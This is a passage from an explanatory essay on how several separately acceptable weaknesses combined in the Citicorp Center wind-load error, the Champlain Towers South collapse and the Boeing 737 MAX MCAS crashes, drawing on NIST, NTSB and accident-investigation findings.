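The joints had four bolts, but by LeMessurier's reasoning a joint like this needed 16. The bolts and the square-wind check were each acceptable by the standards of the day, but LeMessurier regarded the truss classification as a mistake. Citicorp is therefore only partly a case of correlated erosion, since the truss classification should have failed review on its own.

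### A 16-year storm and a secret repair

LeMessurier took his results to Alan Davenport, whose laboratory in Ontario had tested a model of the tower in a wind tunnel during its design. Davenport's team told him the 40% figure was correct in theory but could be higher in a real storm, because the tower would vibrate. They supplied forces for each member, and LeMessurier used them to check each joint. The weakest joint was on the 30th floor, and he believed its failure would bring down the whole building.

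He estimated from the city's weather records that a storm strong enough to break this joint would come once every 16 years on average, or once every 55 years with the damper running. At those rates, the chance of at least one such storm in 50 years is 96% without the damper and 60% with it. For comparison, NIST's typical reliability index for buildings under wind corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.6% over 50 years.

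The 55-year figure assumed that the damper would have power, which a major storm could easily cut. Leslie Robertson, the engineer whom the insurers' lawyers brought in, refused to count the damper as a safety device. Many accounts, including Vardaro's, give 70 miles per hour as the wind speed that would topple the tower. But Morgenstern reports that when lawyers pressed LeMessurier for a speed, he told them that no single figure meant much, because a storm's direction and duration mattered too.

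LeMessurier told Citicorp about the problem on August 2, and the bank agreed to the repair. Crews built plywood enclosures around more than 200 joints, and welders worked from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m., attaching two-inch steel plates over the bolts. Citicorp installed emergency generators for the damper, and officials prepared to evacuate the neighbourhood. On September 1, Hurricane Ella was heading for New York, but it veered out to sea. By then the welders had reinforced the most critical joints, and LeMessurier estimated that the tower could survive a 200-year storm with the damper on. After they finished in October, he estimated that it could survive a 700-year storm without the damper.

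City officials knew the truth, but the bank's press release said there was no danger. LeMessurier supplied the cover story that new data showed slightly higher wind speeds. A newspaper strike then ended most press coverage. An ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) later considered a hypothetical case with very similar facts. NSPE's *Citicorp Center Lessons* (2026) summarises the board's conclusion that neither the structural engineer nor the city engineer should have agreed to the secrecy.

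Secrecy also kept other engineers from checking the calculation. LeMessurier's 30-page report on the errors and the laboratory's wind-tunnel results both stayed out of public view. He discussed the tower at length in a paper for an engineering congress in April 1995 without mentioning the repair. The first detailed recalculation to challenge the diagonal-wind finding came more than 40 years after the repair.

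### NIST recalculates the wind

In *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section* (2019), Park, Duthinh and colleagues at NIST modelled a tower with Citicorp's layout of mid-face legs and V-shaped braces. They used public data from Tokyo Polytechnic University, where researchers had recorded the wind pressure at 500 points on a model of a square tower in a wind tunnel, 1,000 times a second for 30 seconds. They used these records to calculate the forces in the structure at every instant, including the effects of its vibration, assuming a wind of 100 miles per hour at roof level.

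Square wind was worse than diagonal wind in every comparison except for the corner columns, which carried no wind load. In diagonal wind, the largest overturning moment, the turning effect that tends to topple the tower, was 34% lower, and forces in the legs were 20 to 30% lower. The most heavily loaded brace examined had a demand-capacity ratio of 0.82 in square wind and 0.61 in diagonal wind.

The main reason is that square wind also loads the tower in two directions. As air flows past, swirls break away from the sides and shake the building across the wind. In the model, this sideways moment peaked 12% higher than the moment along the wind. The published peaks imply that, at the worst instant, the moments in the two directions were about 6.0 and 2.7 giganewton-metres in square wind (8.7 in total) and about 3.1 each in diagonal wind (6.2 in total). The force in a brace where the two effects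 add is roughly proportional to the total, so diagonal wind would pull on it about 30% less. In Penn State's example, a 30% reduction leaves 1,400 kips of wind tension against 1,600 of compression from gravity, so the bolts would carry no load.

Dat Duthinh, one of the researchers, concluded in NIST's *Blown Away* that if the designers had made the tower safe in head-on wind, it would also have been safe in diagonal wind, whether its joints were bolted or welded. It would then not have needed strengthening.

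The study had several limits, most of which Park and colleagues state. The Tokyo model stood alone on open ground, whereas Citicorp has tall neighbours. The team left out the wind on the sloping roof. They had to choose their own member sizes because they lacked a complete set of blueprints. They also calculated the demands on columns and braces rather than on bolts.

In a 2020 follow-up, Duthinh answered the most serious objection by using the Ontario laboratory's 1975 report on Citicorp, whose tests had included the buildings within 2,000 feet. Those tests also showed higher overturning moments in face winds than in diagonal winds, as LeMessurier himself had said in his 1995 lecture. Duthinh concluded that LeMessurier had apparently treated a diagonal wind as two full face winds whose forces were steady and perfectly correlated. The actual forces fluctuate, and their peaks seldom coincide.

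Duthinh notes that the current American standard applies only 75% of each face load when the two act together. A designer using that rule would still have found diagonal wind to be worse for Citicorp, because in a brace where the loads add, 75% + 75% is 150% of one face load. The case against the 1978 result therefore depends on the instant-by-instant calculation.

Before acting, LeMessurier consulted Davenport, who had helped develop the methods for handling fluctuating wind. Duthinh finds it surprising that the simpler assumption was kept after their meeting.

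### What is still uncertain

NIST's conclusion applies only if the tower was safe in square wind, which is not certain. Subtracting the whole gravity load from the wind tension weakened the joints whatever the wind's direction. In Penn State's example, four bolts reach their limit at the 2,000 kips of tension the designers expected from square wind. Tension 10% higher would overload them by 50%, while eight bolts would hold until the tension was 20% higher. A designer who considered the two directions one at a time would also have underestimated square wind, allowing for a moment of 6.0 when some braces faced the equivalent of 8.7. The bolts may have had enough spare strength to cover this, but the NIST studies did not check whether they did.

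The estimate of one chance in 16 a year is nevertheless no longer credible as the tower's actual risk, because it depended on the force that LeMessurier attributed to diagonal wind. Two reviews of Michael Greenburg's 2025 history of the affair, *The Great Miscalculation*, do not mention NIST's findings, and nor does the NSPE article of 2026. ASCE's review, *An inside look resolving the danger surrounding NYC's Citicorp Tower* (2025), repeats the one-in-16 figure, and Marani's, *‘The Great Miscalculation’ Offers a Riveting Account of a Would-Be Crisis* (2025), calls the collapse a "real-life scenario narrowly avoided". DeCarolis, by contrast, accepts that the repairs may have been unnecessary and that the student's call may have drawn attention to a problem that did not exist.

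The criticism of the original design review does not depend on how dangerous the tower was. ENR's *Author Details Citicorp Tower Design Error and the Race to Fix It*, another review of Greenburg's book, suggests that the fragmented building process may be as much to blame as the switch to bolts. The people who approved the bolts checked them against loads that others had calculated. Those loads depended on which wind directions were considered and how much gravity load was subtracted, choices that had mattered little for the strength of welded joints. Once the joints were bolted, someone needed to recheck both choices, including for wind directions the code did not list. That check might have cleared the tower for diagonal wind, but it should have exposed the missing bolts.

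LeMessurier considered the decisions together, but apparently overestimated how often the peak forces coincide. The laboratory's magnetic tapes held the measurements he needed, but computers in 1978 could not turn them into a record of the stress in every brace. Acting on the higher estimate was reasonable, because the tower might collapse in midtown Manhattan and hurricane season was approaching.

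## Champlain Towers South: five reductions at the same slab connections

Champlain Towers South was a 12-story beachfront condominium building in Surfside, Florida. Early on June 24, 2021, its pool deck fell into the garage below, and minutes later the middle and east parts of the tower collapsed, killing 98 people. The building had stood for 40 years, and the collapse had no obvious trigger such as a storm or explosion. After a five-year investigation, NIST (2026) concluded that the failure began about three weeks earlier, at connections between the deck and its columns. Five things had reduced the safety margin there: an inadequate design, misplaced reinforcing steel, planters that were not on the drawings, paving added in a renovation, and corrosion.

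Champlain Towers South only partly fits the pattern of small reductions that combine. NIST attributes most of the lost margin to the design and the misplaced steel, both large departures that a competent check should have rejected. Only the later additions look small on their own. But all five reduced the margin at the same connections in the same failure scenario, the deck carrying its own permanent weight.

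### Punching shear

Champlain Towers South was a flat-plate building, meaning its concrete slabs mostly sat directly on columns, without beams. In this design, the load on the slab enters each column through a narrow ring of concrete. If the load is too great, the slab bends down around the column, diagonal cracks open, and the slab breaks free, leaving a cone of concrete at the top of the column. Engineers call this punching shear because the column appears to have punched through the slab.

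Bending stretches the top of the slab over a column, so builders put steel bars near the top there. The effective depth is the distance from those bars down to the underside of the slab. Fadden and two colleagues investigated the collapse at the engineering firm Wiss, Janney, Elstner Associates (WJE), which worked for insurers and the condominium association's receivership. Fadden, Iodice and Klein (2025), in *The Champlain Towers South Collapse*, give the punching formula from the 1977 concrete code, which applied to the building:

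capacity in pounds = 4 × √f′c × b₀ × d

Here f′c is the concrete's compressive strength in pounds per square inch, b₀ is the length of the ring in inches, and d is the effective depth in inches. The ring lies d/2 outside the column's faces, so lowering the steel reduces both b₀ and d.

Designers can strengthen these connections by thickening the slab around each column or adding steel across the likely cracks, but the pool deck had neither. It also lacked integrity reinforcement, which helps a damaged slab pass its load to other supports. The American concrete code did not require this reinforcement until 1989.

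### An inadequate design

The structural engineer's drawings, made during design and construction between 1979 and 1981, did not meet the building code then in force. NIST hired a structural design firm to check them independently against both the original codes and current ones. The firm found widespread shortfalls in the bending strength of the pool deck and in the strength of its slab-column connections. In some places the design provided less than half the strength the code required.

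Fadden and colleagues at WJE reached a similar result with their own computer models. They calculated demand-capacity ratios of up to 1.7 for punching and up to 2.0 for bending, where the code allowed no more than 1. The worst connection for punching was at column K-13.1. These figures assume that the designer knew about the topping slab, a sloped layer of concrete added for drainage. The builders installed it during the original construction, but it was not on the drawings.

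Nobody knows whether a reviewer checked the punching strength in 1979 or 1980. NIST (2025) found no records from the original construction and few from the building's early life. Glenn Bell, who co-leads the investigation, has said that one of its two main open questions is why no one discovered these problems at the time.

A design that met the code exactly might also have been weaker than calculated. The punching formula has no term for the amount of steel in the slab, but Fadden and colleagues note that lightly reinforced slabs have failed in tests at as little as half the stress the formula allows. NIST also lists limitations in the codes among the causes.

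### Steel in the wrong place

The construction crew then reduced the capacity of the same connections in three ways. The drawings specified ¾ inch of concrete above the top bars, but NIST generally measured about 2 inches in slabs recovered from the site. Fadden and colleagues found that the excess cover reduced the effective depth by 14%, from 8.125 inches to 7.

The loss of punching strength is larger because the ring shrinks too. For a column 16 inches square, the ring is 4 × (16 + 8.125) = 96.5 inches long as designed and 4 × (16 + 7) = 92 inches as built. Multiplying by the depth gives 784 square inches of concrete to resist punching as designed and 644 as built, so the connection loses 18% of its capacity. If the cover was a full 2 inches, the effective depth was 6.875 inches and the loss was 20%.

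The crew also put too few bars over the columns. The drawings showed 16 top bars in the strip of slab along each column line, and at least four of them had to pass over the column. NIST shows one column with only two bars over it. Near the columns, the bars were also 20 to 40% farther apart than the drawings specified, so each foot of slab had 17 to 29% less steel.

The 1977 punching formula does not include the steel, so a reviewer using it would have found that the wider spacing made no difference to punching strength. But the wider spacing did reduce the slab's bending strength, which is roughly proportional to the amount of steel multiplied by the effective depth. Together, the wider spacing and lower bars removed about 28 to 38% of the bending strength over the columns.

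These errors were easy to miss once concrete hid the bars, but an inspector could have found them with a tape measure before the pour. No available records show whether the engineer approved the changes or an inspector noticed them.

One deviation increased the margin. The pool deck's concrete had an average strength of about 4,500 pounds per square inch, according to Fadden and colleagues, compared with 4,000 in the design. Punching capacity increases with the square root of that strength, so the stronger concrete added only about 6% to the capacity.

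### Planters and paving

The next two reductions raised the demand on the connections instead of lowering their capacity. The finished pool deck had large box-like planters that the drawings didn't show, and they held palm trees for much of the building's life. It isn't clear who decided to add them. Fadden and colleagues could not establish whether the structural engineer had considered them, and a reviewer working from the drawings would not have known about them.

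The paving dates from 1996, when the condominium association renovated the deck because of cracks, leaks and corroding steel. Contractors removed most of the original tile, laid a waterproof membrane, and put concrete pavers on a bed of sand that was more than 4 inches thick in some places. NIST mentions no structural check of the new weight, and describes the deck as already structurally inadequate before the weight was added.

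Where the sand was four inches thick, it added roughly 15% to the design load, before counting the pavers or subtracting the old tile. Four inches of dry sand weighs about 33 pounds per square foot. A slab with an effective depth of 8.125 inches is about 9½ inches thick and weighs about 120 pounds per square foot, and the designer had allowed another 100 for people and other temporary loads.

The paving would probably have exceeded the 5% threshold in the later model code for existing buildings, and an engineer who then recalculated the slab should have found it too weak even without the sand.

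### How much the design error mattered

A sound deck could have carried the extra weight. The 1977 code required designers to multiply permanent loads by 1.4 and temporary ones by 1.7, and to count only 85% of the calculated punching strength. For a deck with 120 pounds per square foot of permanent load and 100 of temporary load, these rules give a safety factor of about 1.8 against punching. The table shows the effect of two of the later reductions on a deck that just met the code and on K-13.1 as drawn, which had a demand-capacity ratio of 1.7.

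| Safety factor under the full design load | Design that just met the code | K-13.1 as drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Built as designed | 1.80 | 1.06 |
| With the steel too low (18% less capacity) | 1.48 | 0.87 |
| With the sand as well (15% more load) | 1.29 | 0.76 |

The code-compliant deck survives after losing nearly two-thirds of its reserve, but the calculation leaves out the planters and corrosion. The deck as drawn had almost no reserve from the start. It probably stood for 40 years because people and furniture never loaded the whole deck to 100 pounds per square foot.

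Fadden and colleagues estimated the loads actually present in 2021. Without accounting for the weakening effects of sparse steel, decades of sustained load, and uneven bending at the columns, they got a demand-capacity ratio of about 0.85 for punching, at which the deck should not have fallen. They believe that including these effects would raise the ratio well above 1, and that the deck had been close to collapse since at least 1996.

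### Corrosion and the timing of the collapse

NIST concluded that long-term corrosion of the steel most likely removed the last of the deck's safety margin before it failed in 2021. It found no sudden overload or other trigger. Design errors and added weight do not explain the timing, and some of the weight was already gone because the palm trees had been removed after a hurricane in 2017.

Nobody chose the corrosion that reduced capacity, but people did decide how to respond to it. It was evident more than 25 years before the collapse and was one reason for the 1996 renovation, but the leaks and rust stains continued afterwards. Salt had penetrated the porous, cracked concrete, and some places held enough chloride to keep the steel corroding.

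Fadden and colleagues at WJE saw only limited corrosion and consider its significance unclear. They emphasize sustained load more, because concrete stressed close to its limit can eventually fail even if the load never changes. NIST accepts that this effect may have affected which day the building collapsed, but not that it explains why the collapse took decades.

The evidence for corrosion is weaker than the evidence for the other four reductions. NIST's investigators recovered few bars from the most critical connections, so they relied on moderate to heavy corrosion in nearby pieces of the deck and on tests showing that moderate corrosion can significantly weaken a connection. Their case also rests partly on elimination, because something must have changed between 1996 and 2021 and corrosion is a plausible candidate. Both investigations agree that the main causes were the design, the construction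 and the added load.

### Testing the explanation

The investigators compared demand with capacity at each connection, as in the load-strength model. To estimate demand, they built detailed finite element models, which divide a structure into small pieces and calculate the forces and movements in each. The models included cracking, corrosion, the slow shrinkage of concrete and its gradual deformation under load.

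To measure the capacity of the deck's slab-column connections, a university laboratory built eight full-scale copies and loaded them until they broke. Each had part of a column and a piece of slab 10 feet 6 inches square, with eight hydraulic jacks around the edge. The concrete contained stone from the Miami-area source that had probably supplied the original builders. Researchers corroded the top steel in some specimens with salt water and an electric current.

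NIST then used critical shear crack theory, the basis of the European rules for punching, to compare the two. In this theory, a diagonal crack carries less force as it widens, and it widens as the slab rotates around the column. Engineers plot how far the slab rotates as the load increases and how much load the crack can carry at each rotation. The connection fails at the load where the two curves meet.

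In this theory, extra weight raises the demand on a connection and also lowers its capacity, because it rotates the slab further. Missing or corroded steel lowers capacity too, by allowing more rotation under the same load. The five reductions therefore interacted, and a reviewer who assessed each one with the others at their design values would have underestimated the effect of most of them.

The analysis identified six connections in the pool deck where the failure could have begun. Photographs and eyewitness accounts narrowed these to K-13.1 and its neighbour, L-13.1.

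As late as June 2025, the team had not ruled out a failure that began in the tower. In some basement columns, the steel bars overlapped too little where they were joined, and water had stood around the column bases. According to Mitrani-Reiser and Bell (2025), in *Summary of the Champlain Towers South NCST Investigation Progress*, laboratory copies of the columns with short overlaps were somewhat weaker, but not weak enough to fail under the loads present that night. The copies also broke explosively, whereas the evidence suggested that any damaged column had at first shortened and kept carrying load. Samples from the column bases showed no deterioration that would have weakened the concrete much.

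The team also rejected sinkholes, foundation failure and a roofing project under way at the time as causes of the collapse. Crews had driven steel sheets into the ground about 9 feet from the basement wall to build a neighbouring tower, and residents had felt the vibrations. NIST calculated that by the time the vibrations reached the critical connections, they were too small to damage them.

### From two connections to the tower

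K-13.1 probably failed in early June. A photograph from June 2, 22 days before the collapse, shows a long crack in a planter wall above the column that does not appear in a photograph from April 2020. At about the same time, a nearby gate jammed because one side had dropped less than half an inch.

The second connection, L-13.1, probably failed about a week before the collapse. The gate jammed again, this time with a drop of about an inch. An eyewitness saw long-standing leaks in the garage ceiling dry up while water began to run down all four sides of the column.

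NIST estimates that the slab sank an inch or two at these columns. The surrounding slab kept it from falling immediately and passed the load to neighbouring columns, whose slab connections had similar defects.

On June 23 a gap opened between a planter and the deck, and a drip in the garage became a stream. The deck began to collapse at least seven minutes before the tower fell. Residents saw the deck go down one bay at a time, from south to north, towards the building. The first 911 caller, at 1:16 a.m., thought there had been an earthquake.

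The deck could have collapsed without destroying the tower, but as it fell, two of its beams tore away from the tower's southern columns and pulled concrete out of the joints. These joints supported 13 stories and already had weaknesses. The floor concrete passing through them had a lower design strength than the column concrete above and below, and most of it had no steel ties to stop the columns' vertical bars from buckling.

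The laboratory made two full-scale copies of this joint, loaded each with 650,000 pounds to represent the weight of the tower, and broke the beam away. The joint lost strength and the column began to drop. In the real building, the joints held for several minutes and then were crushed, and at 1:22 a.m. the middle of the tower came down. This pulled the east part sideways and then left it without support. The east part swayed about 21 inches before its lower columns failed. The west part survived, partly because a concrete wall stopped the collapse from spreading.

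### Missed warnings and unfinished recommendations

People noticed several of the signs and treated at least some of them as separate maintenance problems. Someone repaired the gate after it first jammed, for example, but a week before the collapse it had dropped further. NIST's *Champlain Towers South Investigation Nears Completion of Technical Work* (2025) also reports a sliding glass door that came off its frame. A stuck gate, a cracked planter and a leak each have ordinary explanations, but these were all in one small area above or beside the same few columns. An engineer who plotted them on one plan would have had good reason to examine the slab.

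Fadden and colleagues believe that a punching crack had already formed by November 2020, because a photograph from that month shows mineral deposits on L-13.1. They recommend that engineers who see significant distress in a flat-plate building measure where the steel actually is and recalculate the punching strength. Such analyses and tests recently revealed severe weaknesses in condominium buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Charleston, South Carolina, and residents evacuated both.

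Extra inspections during construction might have caught the misplaced steel, but NIST raises the possibility that mandatory special inspections give builders a false sense of security, because they expect someone else to find their errors. The investigators also want owners to keep quality-assurance records and peer reviews along with the original drawings.

NIST had not published its full report and recommendations by late September 2026. In 2023, it expected to publish them in June 2025, but technical and administrative delays pushed the date back. NIST plans to publish a summary and six technical reports. Mitrani-Reiser and Bell list code enforcement, special inspection, maintenance and periodic building recertification among the possible subjects of the recommendations. NIST's *National Construction Safety Team Advisory Committee (NCSTAC) Meeting Agenda* (2026) scheduled another progress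 review of the investigation for September 23.

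## Boeing 737 MAX: one failed sensor and several separate assessments

The Boeing 737 MAX is an updated version of the 737, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies American aircraft, first approved in 1967. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights one sensor gave a false reading, and in response an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

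Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't and concluded that pilots could cope. That conclusion depended on assumptions about how far MCAS could move the tail, how quickly pilots would react, what warnings they would see and how hard the aircraft would be to trim by hand. Boeing and the FAA accepted these assumptions separately between 2012 and 2017. They weren't all small, since Boeing roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail late in the design. Each looked acceptable only if the others held, and after the false sensor reading, safety depended on all of them during the same flight.

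### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose further up when it is already high. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to counteract this. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash, by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), adds that similar handling meant 737 pilots needed no simulator training to switch to the MAX.

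MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It responded to the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle rose above a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, which also moves the stabiliser. But if the angle still appeared too high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

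The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose and two flight control computers, each of which reads the sensor on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, so MCAS did not use the second sensor, which could have exposed a false reading from the first.

### Functional hazard assessment

Manufacturers use a functional hazard assessment to decide how much protection a function needs. They list the ways the function can fail and rate the effect of each on the aircraft and the people in it as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how often the failure may occur, with a limit of about once in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, once in 10 million for a hazardous one and once in a billion for a catastrophic one.

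Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as major, meaning that it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. KNKT explains that manufacturers generally need a failure modes and effects analysis and a fault tree only for failures rated hazardous or catastrophic, so Boeing did not make a specific fault tree for this one. A failure modes and effects analysis works out what each part's failure would do, while a fault tree works back from an unwanted event to its causes. Either method would probably have drawn attention to the single sensor.

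Boeing rated the failure as hazardous in more extreme manoeuvres, which set a stricter limit on how often it could occur. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes how the safety assessment met this limit by multiplying the chance of a system failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in that part of its flight envelope. MCAS itself could therefore fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The panel noted that this was not a standard industry approach.

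The sensor was reliable enough if its failure was classified as major. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the first crash. With two sensors per aircraft, that is one failure in a million sensor-hours, or ten times the limit for a hazardous failure. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, however. Over 17 years and 240 million flight hours, the wider 737 fleet had 25 stall warnings during or shortly after take-off, mostly from faulty angle-of-attack readings. That is about one in 10 million hours, which is at the hazardous limit but a hundred times the catastrophic limit.

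### The assumptions behind the rating

Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving, pull back on the control column to hold the nose up, and then trim until they no longer had to pull. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure, turning off the electric trim with two cutout switches and trimming by hand with a wheel. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) confirms that these assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and that Boeing used them for all its models.

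Guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so Boeing expected it to travel little more than 1 degree before a pilot responded. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported these times, and traced the three seconds to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Unlike an airline pilot, a test pilot also knows which fault is coming.

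In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed more correction near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees. The high-speed limit changed little, to 0.65 degrees. Boeing considered high speed the more critical case and kept the hazard rating at "major".

The larger limit made the pilots' reaction time matter much more. At 0.27 degrees a second, the original MCAS would have stopped by itself after about two seconds, before pilots were expected to act under the guidance, whereas the revised version could continue for nine seconds.

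Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would fully restore the trim each time. If a pilot instead reverses only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the aircraft ends each cycle half a degree further out of trim. After five cycles, it is 2.5 degrees out of trim, the same as after one uncorrected MCAS movement, and the next movement starts from there.

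Three other decisions made the fault harder to recognise or stop:

- On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts electric nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was operating, because otherwise it would have stopped MCAS from working.
- Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, since it worked in the background and the existing procedures seemed sufficient. The FAA agreed.
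- An alert called AOA DISAGREE should have appeared when the two sensors differed. Boeing had described it in the documents used for certification, but the software did not enable it correctly, and neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed before the aircraft entered service.

The hand-operated trim wheel was the last defence. It becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and as the stabiliser moves further out of position, so reacting slowly could also make recovery more difficult. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review used Boeing's engineering simulator in 2019 and found that it could not reveal this problem, because its trim wheel did not reproduce the forces a pilot would feel.

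### What the simulator tests left out

In late 2012 Boeing tested unintended MCAS operation with pilots in a full-motion engineering simulator. The tests included a stabiliser movement to the full 0.6-degree limit and one equivalent to three seconds of runaway trim, in scenarios of a tightening turn and level flight. The pilots let the stabiliser reach or pass its limit before they recovered, and could hold the nose up with the column alone.

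The engineers produced the fault by moving the simulated stabiliser directly. They wanted to know how pilots would respond to the fault, whatever its cause, so they did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading. In the real aircraft, a false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The computers use the same reading to correct airspeed and altitude, so the captain's and first officer's instruments disagree.

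| What the pilots faced | Boeing's tests | Both accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning, column getting heavier, nose dropping | Yes | Yes |
| False angle-of-attack reading | No | Yes |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes |
| IAS DISAGREE alert (airspeeds differ) | No | Yes |
| ALT DISAGREE alert (altitudes differ) | No | Yes |
| Repeated MCAS activation | Discussed, not simulated | Yes |

It is unclear whether Boeing ever simulated the full 2.5 degrees of movement. KNKT's report describes a low-speed simulator test of the revised limit, which Boeing rated as minor, but later states that the simulations covered only 0.6 degrees. The NTSB reports that pilots repeated the assessment in the simulator after the 2016 change, but does not give the size of the movement. For the three-second fault at low speed, Boeing relied on engineering analysis and ran no new test with pilots.

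Even a test at 2.5 degrees would have missed the main difficulty if it left out the other cockpit warnings. A pilot who sees only a spinning trim wheel has one problem to diagnose. If the stick shaker is also active and the instruments disagree, the pilot has reason to suspect a stall or unreliable airspeed, each of which has its own procedure.

### Three flights with a false reading

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair shop had probably misaligned the replacement, which read about 21 degrees too high. Engineers were supposed to record the results of an installation test but did not, so investigators could not determine whether anyone had done the test properly.

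On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker started at take-off and continued for about 96 minutes. MCAS activated after the crew retracted the flaps. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned the captain that the aircraft was diving. The captain turned off the electric trim after 12 activations, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the problem began. He turned it back on a few minutes later, saw the problem return, turned it off again and landed safely. His maintenance entry mentioned neither the stick shaker nor the runaway stabiliser procedure.

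Lion Air flight 610 took off in the same aircraft the next morning. At the first MCAS activation, the captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, as quickly as assumed in the guidance. But he did not use electric trim, the most important response, until MCAS had moved the stabiliser for ten seconds.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain kept counteracting it while the first officer tried to work through the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Then the captain handed over control, apparently without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75 pounds for short periods. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

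On November 7 the FAA ordered airlines to warn pilots in the flight manual about the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. Pilots were to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight.

Four months later, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, its left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. The captain only partly corrected the first MCAS movement. He countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew turned off the electric trim. The first officer then tried to trim by hand and reported that it was not working.

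About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, as Boeing and the FAA expected, but did so before fully restoring the trim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA consider this mistake when reviewing the procedure. The incomplete trimming made the trim wheel harder to turn, which made it harder for the crew to leave the electric trim off.

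### Why the reviews did not combine these effects

When Boeing analysed combinations of failures in the angle-of-attack system, it examined what it considered the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It treated the two failures as independent and calculated that the combination was too improbable to matter. Boeing did not examine less severe cases separately because this one was already rated catastrophic. It also did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, which made a single false reading dangerous on its own.

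The certification rules for a modified aircraft also did not require anyone to reassess the sensors. The rules cover each change and the parts it affects, and MCAS did not change the sensors, which were the same as on the previous 737. But the sensors could affect MCAS, and the panel recommended that future reviews include anything that could affect a change.

The FAA did raise cumulative effects when considering pilot training. It was concerned that the many differences between the MAX and the previous 737 might together require more training than Boeing proposed. Boeing replied that its earlier projects offered no precedent for assessing the differences together and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016, two months before Boeing increased the MCAS limit.

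Boeing did not update the relevant safety assessment after that increase. It briefed FAA flight-test staff on the wider use of MCAS and revised a separate system description, but the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known. The panel found descriptions of MCAS scattered across several documents and given to groups that had little contact with one another. It believed the FAA would probably have demanded further analysis if its technical staff had known all the details.

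Part of the problem was that the FAA delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, including the review of MCAS safety documents, which it had originally kept for itself. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers.

### How Boeing and the FAA explained the accidents

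*Safety board*, an Associated Press report by Koenig and Krisher, summarises Boeing's view that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. When Indonesia published its findings, Boeing (2019) offered condolences and commended the investigators for working to establish the facts.

The investigators' findings partly support Boeing. KNKT concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines and that using one sensor met all certification requirements. It also listed the misaligned sensor, the incomplete maintenance record and the crew's handling of the emergency among nine contributing factors. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules in treating the MAX as a modified 737 instead of a new type.

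The first Lion Air crew showed that the procedure could work, but they needed nearly four minutes to identify the problem and had a third pilot there to help. Their flight is therefore weak evidence for a rating that relied on pilots responding within seconds.

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said at the time that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed they would, but the NTSB did not judge the pilots' actions. The most important recommendation for combined effects was that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. The board wanted this applied to other airliners as well as the MAX. It also asked for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for systems that tell crews which action to take first when several alerts appear.

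### The redesign and the new rules

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not operate if they differ too much. It can move the stabiliser only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and only so far that pilots can still hold the nose up with the column alone. Boeing also corrected the AOA DISAGREE alert, and the FAA required simulator training.

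After these changes, the earlier assumptions no longer depended on each other. A false reading from one sensor should no longer activate MCAS. If it did, MCAS would move the stabilizer only once, by a limited amount, even if the pilots were slow to trim it out.

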